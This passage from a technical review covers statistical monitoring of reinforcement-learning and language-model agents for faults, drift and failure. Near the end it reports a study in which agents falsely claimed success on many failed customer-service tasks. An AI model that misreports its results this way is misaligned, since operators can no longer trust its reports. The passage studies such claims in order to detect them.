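DEEDEE therefore revises the 2024 result by showing that a detector of correlated noise doesn't need hundreds of features. For severe faults the result still holds, with PEDM far ahead. With noisy observations, DEEDEE beat PEDM in eleven of twelve settings, although Aljaafari and colleagues write that it did so in all twelve. Their table shows the exception, Reacher with strong noise, where PEDM scored 0.87 and DEEDEE 0.82. Their figures for PEDM and DEXTER under correlated noise match those of the 2024 paper to the second decimal, so they probably come from the older runs.

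Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why two features that don't measure autocorrelation can detect it. The variance of the window mean explains most of this. When that variance rises from 0.1 to 0.85, unusually high and low means become common. A detector that scored each window by the distance of its mean from normal would have an AUROC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 that the mean alone achieved in most of the Cartpole settings. The second feature, the sum d, also changes. In a window of ten, it averages 18 with independent noise and about 4 with a correlation of 0.95.

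Both detectors score each sensor separately, so they can't detect that two sensors' readings have stopped moving together if each looks normal by itself. They then average the scores, so a fault in one of 17 sensors changes the final score by only a seventeenth of its effect on that sensor's score.

### Scores that rise by themselves

Both papers compare steps after the fault with steps before it. Steps after the fault come later in the episode, so a score that rises during every healthy episode will appear to detect faults. For example, if the fault begins at a random moment and the analyst pools the steps of many episodes, a detector that outputs only the step number has an AUROC of 0.83. This happens to equal DEXTER's average over its 18 settings with noisy observations.

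DEXTER can score well without detecting how far the episode has progressed. When the agent observed only noise, healthy windows had the same distribution throughout the episode, and DEXTER still scored 0.89 and 0.83. Elapsed time is more likely to explain its scores on Reacher, where healthy observations change during the episode because the arm first moves and then holds still.

Mittag and colleagues measured this effect in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with an eight-number observation and four engine commands. They fitted eight detectors to 30 healthy flights, each up to 500 steps long. They then labelled healthy flights as if a fault had begun at step 166, so an unbiased detector would score 0.5. Six of the eight scored between 0.64 and 0.81.

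To correct for this, they compare each score after the fault with the score at the same step of a healthy flight started from the same random seed. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories drift apart, falls from 0.90 to 0.54 under this comparison. PEDM falls from 0.94 to 0.87 and ranks first on average. A detector based on windows of features, which resembles DEXTER, ranks second with 0.84. DEXTER and DEEDEE are not among the eight detectors tested, so nobody has yet repeated their results with this control.

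The ranking depends on the fault. Mittag and colleagues used nine, with 20 flights each:

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise, sensor dropout, or readings shuffled in time | Window features | 0.998 or more |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Density of observations | 0.997 |
| Engine repeats one command | Density of observations | 0.92 |
| All movements scaled up | PEDM | 0.93 |
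| Movements gradually scaled up | PEDM | 0.87 |
| Readings arrive late | PEDM | 0.70 |
| Movements scaled up only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.64 |

Late readings are hard to detect because each one is normal on its own, so a detector that looks at one observation at a time cannot distinguish them from timely readings. The stuck engine is easier to detect than one might expect, because the spacecraft soon ends up in unusual states. The detector responds to those states, so its alarm gives the operator little information about the cause.

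The first two rows of the table, and the late readings, come from faults that Mittag and colleagues added to the recordings after the flight. The policy never received the faulty readings, so it could not react to them. In real use it would react, which might make the fault more obvious or partly hide it.

Detectors with high AUROCs didn't always raise alarms quickly, but their delays aren't comparable because different thresholds gave them different false alarm rates. PEDM's threshold was its highest score on held-out healthy data. With the movements scaled up, it took an average of 297 steps to raise an alarm, out of a possible 334, while the window features took 27. For the fault in the last row, the fastest detector was a CUSUM with an AUROC of 0.47. That is slightly worse than guessing at separating faulty from healthy flights, so most of its early alarms were probably due to chance.

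### Comparing sequences of states

The unit of comparison can also be an entire episode. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (Lee and Shim, 2025) treats each episode as a string, with one symbol for each state, and measures its distance from a reference string using methods that spelling checkers use. One such measure, the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other.

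The first task is a maze of 25 cells in which the agent moves as intended 80% of the time and sideways otherwise. The best route passes through eight cells. If the agent slips down at the second cell, it walks along the row below and rejoins the route at the fifth cell. Two cells differ from the best route, so the distance is 2. If the agent bumps into a wall at the start and stays in place, one cell appears twice and the distance is 1.

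Lee and Shim then disturbed the transition probabilities by random amounts, at four levels of severity. They generated 1,000 episodes for each setting and compared the average distances with a t-test. Of ten distance and similarity measures, three detected all eight changes (four with a deterministic policy and four with a random one). None raised a false alarm in ten comparisons without a change, but ten comparisons are too few to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 26%.

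The agent's average distance from the best route didn't grow steadily with the disturbance. With the deterministic policy, it was 2.65 in the original maze but only 2.19 at the second disturbance level. A random disturbance can make a maze easier, so someone still has to find out whether a change the method detects is bad.

In the second task, CartPole, the state consists of four continuous numbers. Lee and Shim divided the range of each into ten parts, which gives 10,000 possible symbols. Two of the measures detected all 14 small changes in gravity or pole length. But Lee and Shim trained a new agent for each setting, and even two agents trained in the same environment may balance the pole differently, so the experiment can't show that gravity or pole length was responsible. A better control would be to retrain the agent without changing anything else. An experiment meant to test monitoring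 of a deployed agent should freeze the policy.

The t-test treats all the distances as independent, but each maze episode contributes several overlapping comparisons, and each CartPole episode is compared with many others. With 100 episodes on each side, there are 10,000 pairs but only 200 independent episodes, so the p-values are likely to be too small. Computing one distance per episode from a single fixed reference would avoid this problem, and an analyst could then rank or chart the distances like returns.

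### Estimated states

When sensors are noisy, an agent may act on an estimate of the state. The classic method is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960. In the simplest case, the state is a single number that follows a random walk, and the sensor adds noise:

x_t = x_{t−1} + w_t, y_t = x_t + v_t.

Let the sensor noise v_t have variance 1 and the random steps w_t variance 0.05. The filter predicts that the state will stay where it was. The difference between the reading and this prediction is the innovation, ν_t = y_t − x̂_{t−1}, and the filter moves its estimate a fraction of the way towards the reading:

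x̂_t = x̂_{t−1} + Kν_t.

The fraction K is called the gain. With these variances, the best gain settles at 0.2.

A chart of the estimates themselves would be useless, because they wander as the state does. In an episode that starts from a known state, their variance is about 5 after 100 steps and 50 after 1,000. The estimation errors, e_t = x_t − x̂_t, are at least stationary once the gain has settled, but substituting the equations into one another gives

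e_t = 0.8e_{t−1} + 0.8w_t − 0.2v_t.

Each error retains 80% of the previous one, so the correlation at lag one is 0.8. A 3-sigma chart of long averages that assumes independent errors would have a false alarm rate of 32%. The errors can be calculated only in a simulator or where a more accurate instrument measures the true state.

The innovations are available everywhere and are uncorrelated. Each innovation is the error in the previous estimate plus the new random step and the new sensor noise, ν_t = e_{t−1} + w_t + v_t. Its covariance with the innovation before it has two parts, which cancel. The filter corrected only 20% of the earlier prediction error, which has variance 0.25, so the remaining 80% contributes 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. The filter also moved its estimate by 20% of the earlier sensor noise, which has variance 1, and this contributes −0.2 × 1 = −0.2.

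They cancel only if the model is right. If the variance of the random steps quadruples and the filter keeps its gain of 0.2, the variance of the innovations rises from 1.25 to 1.67 and their lag-one correlation rises from 0 to 0.2. Correlated innovations are therefore a sign that something has changed.

The policy's actions need not affect the innovations. If an action moves the robot by a known amount, the filter includes that amount in its prediction, so the action doesn't change the difference between prediction and observation. When the policy cancels a constant push, the push may not show up in a chart of positions, but it still shows up in a chart of innovations. A push of 0.1 per step raises the average innovation to 0.5, because the filter's estimate always lags behind the robot's true position.

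A constant sensor error is much harder to detect. If the sensor starts reading 1 too high, the next innovation is 1 higher on average, the following one 0.8, then 0.64, and so on, because the filter's estimate gradually shifts toward the wrong reading. Residual charts lose power in the same way when the forecast adapts to a fault. In this model, a permanent sensor error looks exactly like a single jump in the state. Even with the best weights and a known starting time, a one-sided 5% test has only a 44% chance of detecting the error of 1, and more readings barely raise that chance.

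### The start of an episode

At a reset, the filter is less certain of the state than it will be later. Suppose the starting position has variance 4. The first reading then deserves much more trust than the prediction, so the gain starts at 0.8 and falls towards 0.2. The innovations start with a larger variance too. A chart with fixed limits, at three times their eventual standard deviation, gives the following false alarm rates:

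| Step | Gain | Variance of the innovation | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 5.00 | 13.4% |
| 2 | 0.46 | 1.85 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 1.51 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 0.28 | 1.39 | 0.4% |
| Much later | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.27% |

Over 50 healthy episodes, the first step alone would cause about seven false alarms. The innovations are uncorrelated from the start but not identically distributed.

The analyst can correct for this using the variance S_t of each innovation, which the filter already calculates to find the gain. Dividing ν_t by √S_t gives a normalised innovation with variance 1 at every step. If the noise is normal and the model is right, including the variance of the starting position, the normalised innovations are i.i.d. standard normal. An ordinary Shewhart chart or CUSUM then has its textbook average run length, even with resets. With d sensors, ν_t is a vector and S_t is its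 covariance matrix, and the analyst computes ν_tᵀS_t⁻¹ν_t, which has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom under the same assumptions. S_t has only d² entries because the model accounts for the dependence between steps.

Few deployed agents fit this description exactly. For example, a walking robot's motion changes abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground. Filters for such systems rely on approximations, which can leave some correlation in the innovations.

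### Learned states

Many agents that act on incomplete observations use a recurrent neural network, which stores a list of numbers called the recurrent state and updates it with each observation. The state plays the same role as a filter's estimate, but the network is trained to help the agent choose good actions. This training does not make the state's changes uncorrelated or give them a known variance, and there is no counterpart to S_t. For example, one number in the state might be a slow average, equal to 0.9 times its previous value plus 0.1 times the latest reading. Even if the readings are independent, this number has a correlation of 0.9 at lag one.

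The recurrent state usually starts at zero in each episode and takes time to accumulate information, so its distribution changes after a reset, as that of a filter's estimate does. It may also lack information about faults that didn't affect reward during training. Two networks trained on the same task can store the same information in different ways, so reference data from one agent can't be used to monitor another.

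An analyst can train a second network to predict the mean and variance of the next observation from the recurrent state and the action. If those predictions were exactly right, the network's normalised errors would behave like normalised innovations. The analyst can measure how close they come by checking their variance at each step and their correlations across steps on healthy episodes held out from training. Any remaining dependence will make a textbook threshold inaccurate, so it is safer to set the threshold by resampling whole episodes.

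## Are value estimates easier to monitor than rewards?

A value estimate predicts the return still to come, so it can fall before the rewards do. When a walking robot begins to tip over, its reward for that step may still be normal, but the value estimate should already be low. An operator who can't read the agent's value estimates can train a separate value function on the reference episodes by fitting it to the rewards that followed each observation.

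### Charting the values themselves

In the first gait model, a robot with a steady gait and n rewards still to come has the value

V = 1.8n + 20(1 − 0.99^n),

and an uneven gait lowers this by 100(1 − 0.99^n). Over a healthy 1,000-step episode, the value falls from 1,820 to about 2 simply because time runs out. The values of a whole episode have a standard deviation of about 520, which puts the lower 3-sigma limit far below zero. A chart with that limit would stay silent even if the robot stopped earning anything.

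Subtracting the healthy mean at each step removes the countdown but not the dependence between successive values, which are predictions of largely the same rewards. Suppose a delivery robot carries ten parcels. At each step it delivers the oldest one, earns that parcel's reward and picks up a new one. If the parcels' rewards vary independently, the robot's rewards are i.i.d. Its value is the total reward for the ten parcels on board plus an average amount for later ones. Successive values share nine parcels, so their correlation is 0.9. A 3-sigma chart of long averages, with limits calculated as if the values were independent, would have a false alarm rate of 34%.

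### Temporal-difference errors

A better signal is how far each prediction turns out to be wrong one step later. The temporal-difference error is

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where r_t is the reward, s_t the state and γ the discount factor, which is 1 without discounting. The exact value V(s_t) is the average of r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) from that state. In a healthy agent, the error therefore has mean zero given everything that happened earlier in the episode. Mathematicians call such errors martingale differences. They are uncorrelated, because the later of any two errors averages zero whatever the earlier one was, and so their product averages zero too.

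For the delivery robot, the error is the new parcel's reward minus the average reward of a parcel (except near the end of the episode, when new parcels no longer count). These errors are i.i.d., as a standard chart requires. If the parcels become less valuable, the errors fall when the robot picks up the first less valuable parcel, but the rewards don't fall until it delivers that parcel.

In general, the errors are uncorrelated but not identically distributed. Early in an episode of the gait model, a steady robot has an error of +0.2 at most steps and −99.8 when its gait turns uneven. The variance is about 20 in the steady gait and 79 in the uneven one, and it shrinks towards zero as the episode ends. A 3-sigma chart of single errors would flag nearly every change of gait, or about three per healthy episode. The variance of an average is no longer a problem, since it can be calculated from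 the variances of the single errors without any covariances.

### Subtracting the value of the start

If an analyst adds up the undiscounted errors of an episode, every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The value after the last step is zero, which leaves

δ_0 + δ_1 + … + δ_{T−1} = return − V(s_0).

Suppose half of all episodes start in a state worth 10 and the other half in a state worth 0, and that everything after the start adds noise with variance 1. The start contributes a variance of 25, so the return has variance 26. The difference between the return and the start value has variance 1. If a fault lowers every return by 1, a one-sided 5% test needs 223 episodes to detect it with 90% power when applied to the returns, but only 9 when applied to the differences.

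This subtraction also hides changes in the share of good starts. If that share drops from 50% to 40%, the mean return falls from 5 to 4, but the difference still averages zero. An operator who cares about this can chart the start values separately, which is easy because there is one per episode.

Value estimates make it possible to monitor an agent before an episode ends. After t steps, the temporal-difference errors sum to the rewards so far plus V(s_t), minus V(s_0). This sum is the current forecast of the return minus the original forecast. It is useful even in a board game whose only reward comes at the end, because the value estimate changes from move to move.

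### After something changes

With discounting, the temporal-difference errors in an episode, each weighted by γ^t, sum to the discounted return minus V(s_0). This follows from algebra, so it still holds after a fault if V remains the old value function. If the distribution of starting states is also unchanged, the average of V(s_0) over episodes is the expected discounted return before the fault. The expected weighted sum of the errors therefore equals the change in expected discounted return.

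The individual errors show where the change acts. In state s, the mean error after the change is

[r′(s) − r(s)] + γ × Σ over next states s′ of [P′(s′ | s) − P(s′ | s)] × V(s′),

where r and P are the old mean reward and transition probabilities, and r′ and P′ are the new ones. The mean error is zero in any state where neither has changed. It is also zero where the robot now reaches different states of equal value, as when a warehouse robot moves to an equally good aisle.

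In an earlier example, a fault doubled the probability of a steady gait turning uneven. Early in an episode, this fault gives steady steps a mean error of −0.2 and leaves the mean for uneven steps at zero. Over the episode, the mean errors add up to −126, which is the fall in the expected return. Every episode begins with the same value, so the sum of all errors has the same standard deviation as the return, 161. The sum over steady steps alone has a standard deviation of 118, and its mean still falls by 126. A test on this sum therefore needs only about half as many episodes as a test on the sum of all errors, but somebody has to guess which steps to look at.

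Forecast recovery can weaken monitoring of temporal-difference errors, as it does residual charts. If rewards follow an AR(1) process with coefficient φ and the state is the current reward, the undiscounted temporal-difference error far from the end of the episode is the forecast residual divided by 1 − φ.

Some monitors track prediction errors in the reward and the observations separately. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), a learned model of the environment predicts both, and an error more than three standard deviations from its rolling mean counts as a change. The method monitors both because reward errors may be sparse or late, while observation errors don't show how much a change matters for the task. The temporal-difference error combines the two, and an unexpected next state affects it only as much as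 that state changes the estimated value.

### Estimators from poker

Subtracting a start value is a case of a general method called control variates, which researchers have developed furthest in poker. In a match against the program Claudico, professionals won by over 9 big blinds per 100 hands, a huge margin, but after 80,000 hands the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) cite this match in *AIVAT* as a reason to remove luck from the results.

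The method, called the advantage sum, adds a correction for each chance event. The correction is the average estimated value over all the cards the dealer could have turned up, minus the estimated value after the card that came. For example, if a card is equally likely to leave a player with a hand worth +6 or −6, the method subtracts 6 from the result of a player who gets the good card. The correction averages zero for any value function, so even bad estimates don't bias the result.

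The variance of the corrected return depends on how accurate the estimates are. In the example with starts worth 10 and 0, suppose the analyst estimates them at 8 and 2. The variance is then 5 instead of 26. If the estimates are the wrong way round, at 0 and 10, the variance rises to 101, but the mean is still correct.

An earlier tool, MIVAT, corrects only for chance events such as cards. AIVAT also corrects for the random choices of any player whose strategy is known, and averages over the other private cards that player could have held. The table gives the standard deviation per game, in chips, when one player's strategy is known.

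| Game and opponent | Chips won | MIVAT | AIVAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc hold'em (a tiny poker game), against itself | 3.51 | 2.33 | 0.006 |
| Leduc hold'em, against random calls and raises | 5.76 | 4.41 | 1.44 |
| No-limit Texas hold'em, against itself | 25.96 | 21.29 | 8.10 |
| No-limit Texas hold'em, against a stronger player | 26.31 | 21.55 | 8.30 |

In the first row, the value estimates were almost exact and removed nearly all the effect of luck. In the second row, the same estimates fitted the play less well. The Texas hold'em estimates came from a much simpler version of the game, yet they reduced the number of hands needed by a factor of ten. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that the method worked even better with the poker program DeepStack.

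A monitor can't copy this method completely, because a fault may well change how a robot's states follow one another, whereas the probabilities of a shuffled deck stay fixed. If an analyst subtracted every temporal-difference error from the return, only V(s_0) would remain, and it would look normal even after the robot broke down. The analyst should subtract only luck whose probabilities the fault can't affect. This includes the starting state, if the operator assigns tasks at random, and the agent's random choice of actions, since a frozen policy fixes those probabilities.

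The value function must also be fitted to data other than the data being evaluated. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) evaluated 10,000 published poker hands played by the program Pluribus and human professionals, using a value function fitted to those same hands to minimise the variance. Every player then appeared to win more than 2,000 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are the others' losses. Players consider even 100 immense. With other fits, Kim and Sandholm could "prove" that a given player had won or had lost, with absurdly small p-values. An operator should therefore fix the value function before looking at live data.

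### Learned value functions

The results for exact values weaken when an agent or analyst has to learn the values. If the learned value is V(s) + b(s), where b is the bias, each temporal-difference error gains an extra term, γb(s_{t+1}) − b(s_t). Over a complete undiscounted episode, these terms cancel except for the bias at the start, so the sum of the errors is much less sensitive to poor estimates than the individual errors are.

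The extra terms make the errors correlated. If a value function for the gait model ignores the gait and outputs 1.8 times the number of steps left, its errors are the reward minus 1.8. Late in an episode, neighbouring errors therefore have a correlation of 0.99, the same as neighbouring rewards. Noise in the estimates instead makes neighbouring errors negatively correlated. If the bias varies independently from step to step with variance 1, and the true errors also have variance 1, the correlation is −1/3. Limits for long averages are 1.7 times too wide if they ignore this negative correlation.

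Time limits can produce a large error at the end of every healthy episode. Suppose the robot earns 2 per step, the discount factor is 0.99, and the observation contains no clock. The learned value may stay near 200 for the whole episode. If the monitor sets the value to zero at the time limit, the last temporal-difference error is about 2 + 0 − 200 = −198.

Discounting also makes late faults hard to detect by monitoring the return, because an error at step 500 has a weight of only 0.007 in the discounted sum. An analyst can weight all the errors equally instead. The errors still average zero in a healthy agent, but their sum no longer measures the change in the return exactly.

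States missing from the training data are harder to deal with, and faults tend to produce them. Suppose the robot falls over in a way not seen in training. An exact value function would drop from 200 to 0, giving a single error of about −200. A learned one may continue to output 200, which makes the error 0 + 0.99 × 200 − 200 = −2 per step, equal in size to the reward that the robot no longer earns. Monitoring the error would then still detect the fall from the missing rewards, though without the early warning, while a chart of the value estimates alone would show nothing wrong.

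*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that a sudden change makes the learned values wrong and so produces unusually large temporal-difference errors. These errors are a problem for the learning agent in that paper, but a monitor can use them to detect the change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) shows that two common ways of calculating the error, as the difference between successive predictions or between a target and a prediction, can give different numbers in deep networks. The reference and live errors should therefore be calculated the same way.

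These problems make textbook thresholds unsafe, so the threshold should again be set by resampling whole episodes that were not used to train the value function. It is uncertain whether the resulting test would outperform one on the rewards. Greenberg and Mannor tested only reward statistics, and none of the eight detectors in the benchmark by Mittag and colleagues uses value estimates as its main signal.

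### A test for changes in the Q-function

A Q-function gives the expected return for each action in each state, and the optimal Q-function assumes that all later actions are optimal. In *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shi, Wu and Fryzlewicz test whether the optimal Q-function stayed the same over a period. For each candidate change time, they estimate the function separately from the data before and after that time. They give the difference between the two estimates less weight near the ends of the period, where one estimate is based on little data. The largest weighted difference is the test statistic.

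To find out how large this statistic becomes by chance, they multiply each estimated temporal-difference error by an independent standard normal number and recompute the difference. They repeat this 2,000 times in their simulations. The method works because the random multipliers reproduce the variance of the true errors, and those errors have no covariances to preserve, since their mean is zero given the past.

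In four simulated scenarios, the test kept to its 5% false alarm rate. It failed to do so in a fifth scenario, modelled on health data, when the tested period began exactly at a change. The first few states after the change had a very different distribution from later ones, and starting five time points later solved the problem. An episodic agent goes through a similar transition after every reset, so an analyst would have to check the false alarm rate on episodes in which the agent is working normally.

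The health data come from the 2018 Intern Health Study of doctors in their first year of training. Each week for 26 weeks, each intern had a 1/4 chance of receiving activity suggestions from an app. The state includes steps, sleep and mood, and the reward is the average daily step count. Li and colleagues searched the first 22 weeks for changes and used the last four to evaluate new policies.

| Specialty | Interns | Changes found | Estimated daily steps, policy from recent data | Estimated daily steps, policy from all data |
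|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 141 | At least one | 8,237 | 8,108 |
| Paediatrics | 211 | Probably two | 7,883 | 7,925 |
| Family practice | 125 | None | 8,063 | 8,063 |

These results use a discount factor of 0.9. In paediatrics, discarding the older data made the results worse, probably because conditions after the second change resembled those before the first. The step counts are model estimates, since nobody tested the new policies on interns.

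The test doesn't carry over directly to a frozen agent. The study randomised the messages, so its data include outcomes with and without one. An agent that always takes the same action in a given state provides no such comparison. The optimal Q-function can also change while the agent's return stays the same, for instance when a shortcut opens that the agent never takes. An analyst could avoid both problems by comparing estimates of the frozen policy's own value function before and after each candidate time.

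### Predicting failure in robots

If an undiscounted task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the value is the probability of success. The temporal-difference errors before the end are then changes in that probability, so the monitor needs no reward until the outcome.

If the predicted probabilities are exact, even a fixed threshold on the raw prediction can warn of failure in the current episode. If the probability of failure starts at 10% and the monitor raises an alarm when it reaches 50%, an unchanged robot triggers an alarm in at most 20% of episodes, and at least half of those episodes fail. But a robot that has always failed in 10% of its episodes will set off the alarm regularly, so to detect a change the operator must compare the rate of alarms or failures with the reference data.

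In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a monitor of this kind for a simulated robot arm that performs ten kitchen tasks. They recorded 200 runs per task and trained five networks to estimate a value that ranges from −1 at success to +1 far from success. The monitor averages the estimates across the five networks and the last three time points, and a planner takes over briefly when the average exceeds a threshold.

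Early values are high even in good runs, because the arm has not yet moved. The threshold therefore starts near 1 and drops to almost 0 over about 120 frames. In a comparison on four tasks, replacing this schedule with a fixed threshold of 0 cut the success rate from 82% to 74%. Using one network instead of five lowered it by about the same amount.

Over 3,000 trials, the monitor raised an alarm in 94% of those the arm would have failed without help and 16% of those it would have completed successfully. Since the arm succeeded 73% of the time by itself, about 31% of the alarms were false. The rates differed greatly between tasks. In the hardest task, putting a wine bottle on a rack, the monitor raised an alarm in 211 of 300 trials, although only 141 would have failed, so it must have flagged at least 44% of the trials that would have succeeded.

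This monitor still worked after a moderate change in the policy. After Crosby and colleagues fine-tuned the robot's network on successful runs, the old monitor caught 88% of failures in one task, compared with 87% before. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, report a much worse result after larger changes. They replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms and trained each monitor on the network's internal activations from ten runs of one task. The monitors' AUROC for separating failed from successful runs of the same task fell from 0.62 on the original task to 0.54 after a switch to another task or policy version. This was a severe test because the switch also changed the network whose activations the monitor reads.

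The same study tested a simpler monitor in simulations that included dimmer light and moved cameras. This monitor measured only how far a run's activations were from those of earlier successful runs, but it ranked failures better than the frozen predictor in four of six sets of tasks. That fits the concern that a learned prediction may be wrong in unfamiliar states, even though the unfamiliarity itself is easy to measure.

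Elapsed time can also inflate a failure predictor's score. In the simulations, every failed run lasted until the time limit, while successful runs ended earlier. On one set of tasks, a predictor using only elapsed time would have caught every failure, with false alarms in 10% of successful runs. When Jadhav and colleagues compared only the part of each run before the earliest success, this predictor did no better than guessing.

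### Predicting failure in language-model agents

Programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks have similar monitors. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) trains a second language model to predict after each step whether a software-repair agent will fail. It sets the alarm threshold so that the monitor stops a fixed share of the runs that would have succeeded. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that, with that share at 5%, stopping and restarting unpromising runs reduced the text the agent had to process by 15% to 20%.

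The second paper examines how well such a monitor performs when the comparison is limited to runs of the same model on the same task. This is the start-value problem again. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate. A monitor that recognises hard tasks but uses no information from the run has an AUROC of 0.90 over all runs and 0.5 within each task. An operator could use it to help decide which tasks to attempt, but not to detect whether the agent has got worse.

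Predictions made early in a run may also be of little use. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tracked several measures of a model's uncertainty through long search tasks and found that intermediate values had limited ability to predict failure. An agent with low confidence halfway through may switch to a better line of search, and a confident one may still go wrong. The paper recommends retrying after the run, guided by confidence at the last step.

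An agent's own claim of success is another unreliable prediction. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 runs of customer-service tasks and 1,879 runs of tasks in simulated apps. The agent claimed success in 45% to 48% of its failures in some customer-service domains, but in only 3% in another domain. Language-model judges were poor at catching these false claims. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies reached AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.95 on tasks outside their training data, and found four to eight times as many false claims as the best judge for the same amount of human checking.

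## What if the episodes themselves are not independent and alike?

The episode bootstrap joins reference episodes in random order, which is valid only if the episodes are i.i.d., as Greenberg and Mannor assume. If each episode affects the next, the random order removes that dependence, just as shuffling steps removes the dependence within an episode. Suppose the correlation between the returns of neighbouring episodes is 0.5 and halves with each further episode of separation. The mean of 50 returns then has 2.9 times the variance that the bootstrap estimates, and a nominal 5% test raises a false alarm 17% of the time.

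### Tasks that arrive in runs

Suppose again that half of an agent's tasks are easy (90% success) and half are hard (10% success). If they arrive in random order, an operator who raises an alarm at 18 or fewer successes in 50 episodes gets a false alarm about 3% of the time. But similar tasks often arrive together, for example when a warehouse works through one customer's fragile orders. If tasks of the same kind come in runs of ten, the task type is drawn at random only five times in 50 episodes, and the false alarm rate is about 22%.

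The mix of tasks can also change for good, which can either cause a false alarm or hide a real fault:

| Situation | Share of easy tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Same agent, more hard tasks | 30% | 90% | 10% | 34% |
| Worse agent, more easy tasks | 70% | 70% | 10% | 52% |

The analyst can correct for the mix of tasks by subtracting from each outcome (1 or 0) the reference success rate for that kind of task, which works like subtracting the value of the start. The average difference is then 0 in the second row and −0.14 in the third. The subtraction also reduces the variance from 0.25 to 0.09, so a test needs 64% fewer episodes to detect a given fall in the success rate. As with start values, the operator has to chart the mix of tasks separately, and a new kind of task has no reference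 data.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same approach for comparing two language models that answer the same questions. In his example, the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. He writes that comparing them question by question reduces the variance of the difference by a third, but his formula gives a reduction of one half.

### Several attempts at one prompt

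Language-model training often repeats tasks on purpose. In a popular method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes several responses to each prompt. Each response then gets an advantage, which *Prompt replay* (2026) describes as its reward minus the mean reward of the other responses to that prompt. Eight responses per prompt is common. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), for example, tried 4, 8, 16 and 32.

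Each attempt is a short episode, and someone watching the training run may want to chart the mean reward of each batch. Take a batch of 100 prompts with 8 attempts each, and let two attempts at the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. That is roughly what happens if the model succeeds 85% of the time on half of the prompts and 15% of the time on the other half. Each attempt is correlated with the seven others in its group, so the variance of the mean is

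1 + (8 − 1) × 0.5 = 4.5

times what it would be for 800 independent attempts. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ the correlation within a group. Dividing 800 by 4.5 gives 178, so the 800 attempts are worth about 178 independent ones for estimating the mean. A chart that treats them as independent has its 3-sigma limits only 1.41 true standard deviations from the mean, and 16% of healthy batches fall outside them.

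More attempts per prompt hardly help, because m attempts with correlation ρ are equivalent to only m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, eight attempts are equivalent to 1.78 independent ones, and a thousand to just under 2. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found even stronger dependence when a model rated the same item repeatedly. On one benchmark, ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

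The design effect is also large in ordinary evaluations. In a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was 3.05 times the one that treats questions as independent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, in which the model answered 328 prompts five times each and four prompts led to a harmful response. The 1,640 responses can't count as independent trials, because about half of the responses to one of those four prompts were harmful. Counting prompts instead gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that lead to a harmful response. The card doesn't provide enough information to calculate the share of responses that were harmful.

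To set limits for the mean reward, the analyst should resample prompts, keeping all of each prompt's attempts together. This works poorly with few prompts, however many attempts each has. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared ways of calculating intervals for clustered questions, and only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters was reliable at every sample size.

The same dependence becomes an advantage when two models attempt the same prompts. Suppose an operator compares the current model with an older copy, each making 8 attempts at 100 prompts. If they attempt different prompts, the difference between their mean rewards has a variance of 9σ²/800, where σ² is the variance of a single reward. If they attempt the same prompts, and the same ones are hard for both, the differences in difficulty cancel and the variance falls to σ²/800. *Who Gets Named* (2026) shows both effects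 in one dataset, in which four models answered 120 prompts five times each. The 2,400 answers were equivalent to only 407 independent ones for comparing groups of prompts, but the clustering made comparisons between models more precise.

GRPO's advantages can't replace this comparison. They add up to zero within each group, so their mean is zero whether the model is improving or collapsing.

### Wear, memory and shared surroundings

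Wear gradually changes the distribution of returns. Suppose ordinary wear lowers a robot's mean return by 0.01 standard deviations per episode, and the analyst records 300 reference episodes. By the end, the mean return is 1.5 standard deviations below the reference average. A test on the next 50 episodes will almost certainly raise an alarm, although the robot is wearing out at the normal rate. If a mechanic then fits new parts, the mean return rises to 1.5 standard deviations above the reference average. A fault that lowers it by one standard deviation would then go unnoticed, because the mean would still be above the reference average.

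The analyst can account for wear by matching robots by age, comparing one that has run for 500 hours with others at 500 hours. If those other robots aged normally, ordinary wear no longer causes alarms, but unusually fast wear still does. Averaging over more reference episodes doesn't remove the alarms caused by ordinary wear.

An agent may also keep a memory between episodes. If an office assistant saves a wrong telephone number in its notes, it may fail at every later task that needs the number. Bad episodes then come in clusters, which raises the false alarm rate. Memory can also hide a fault. An agent that has improved by remembering useful facts can lose all that improvement before its returns fall below the original reference.

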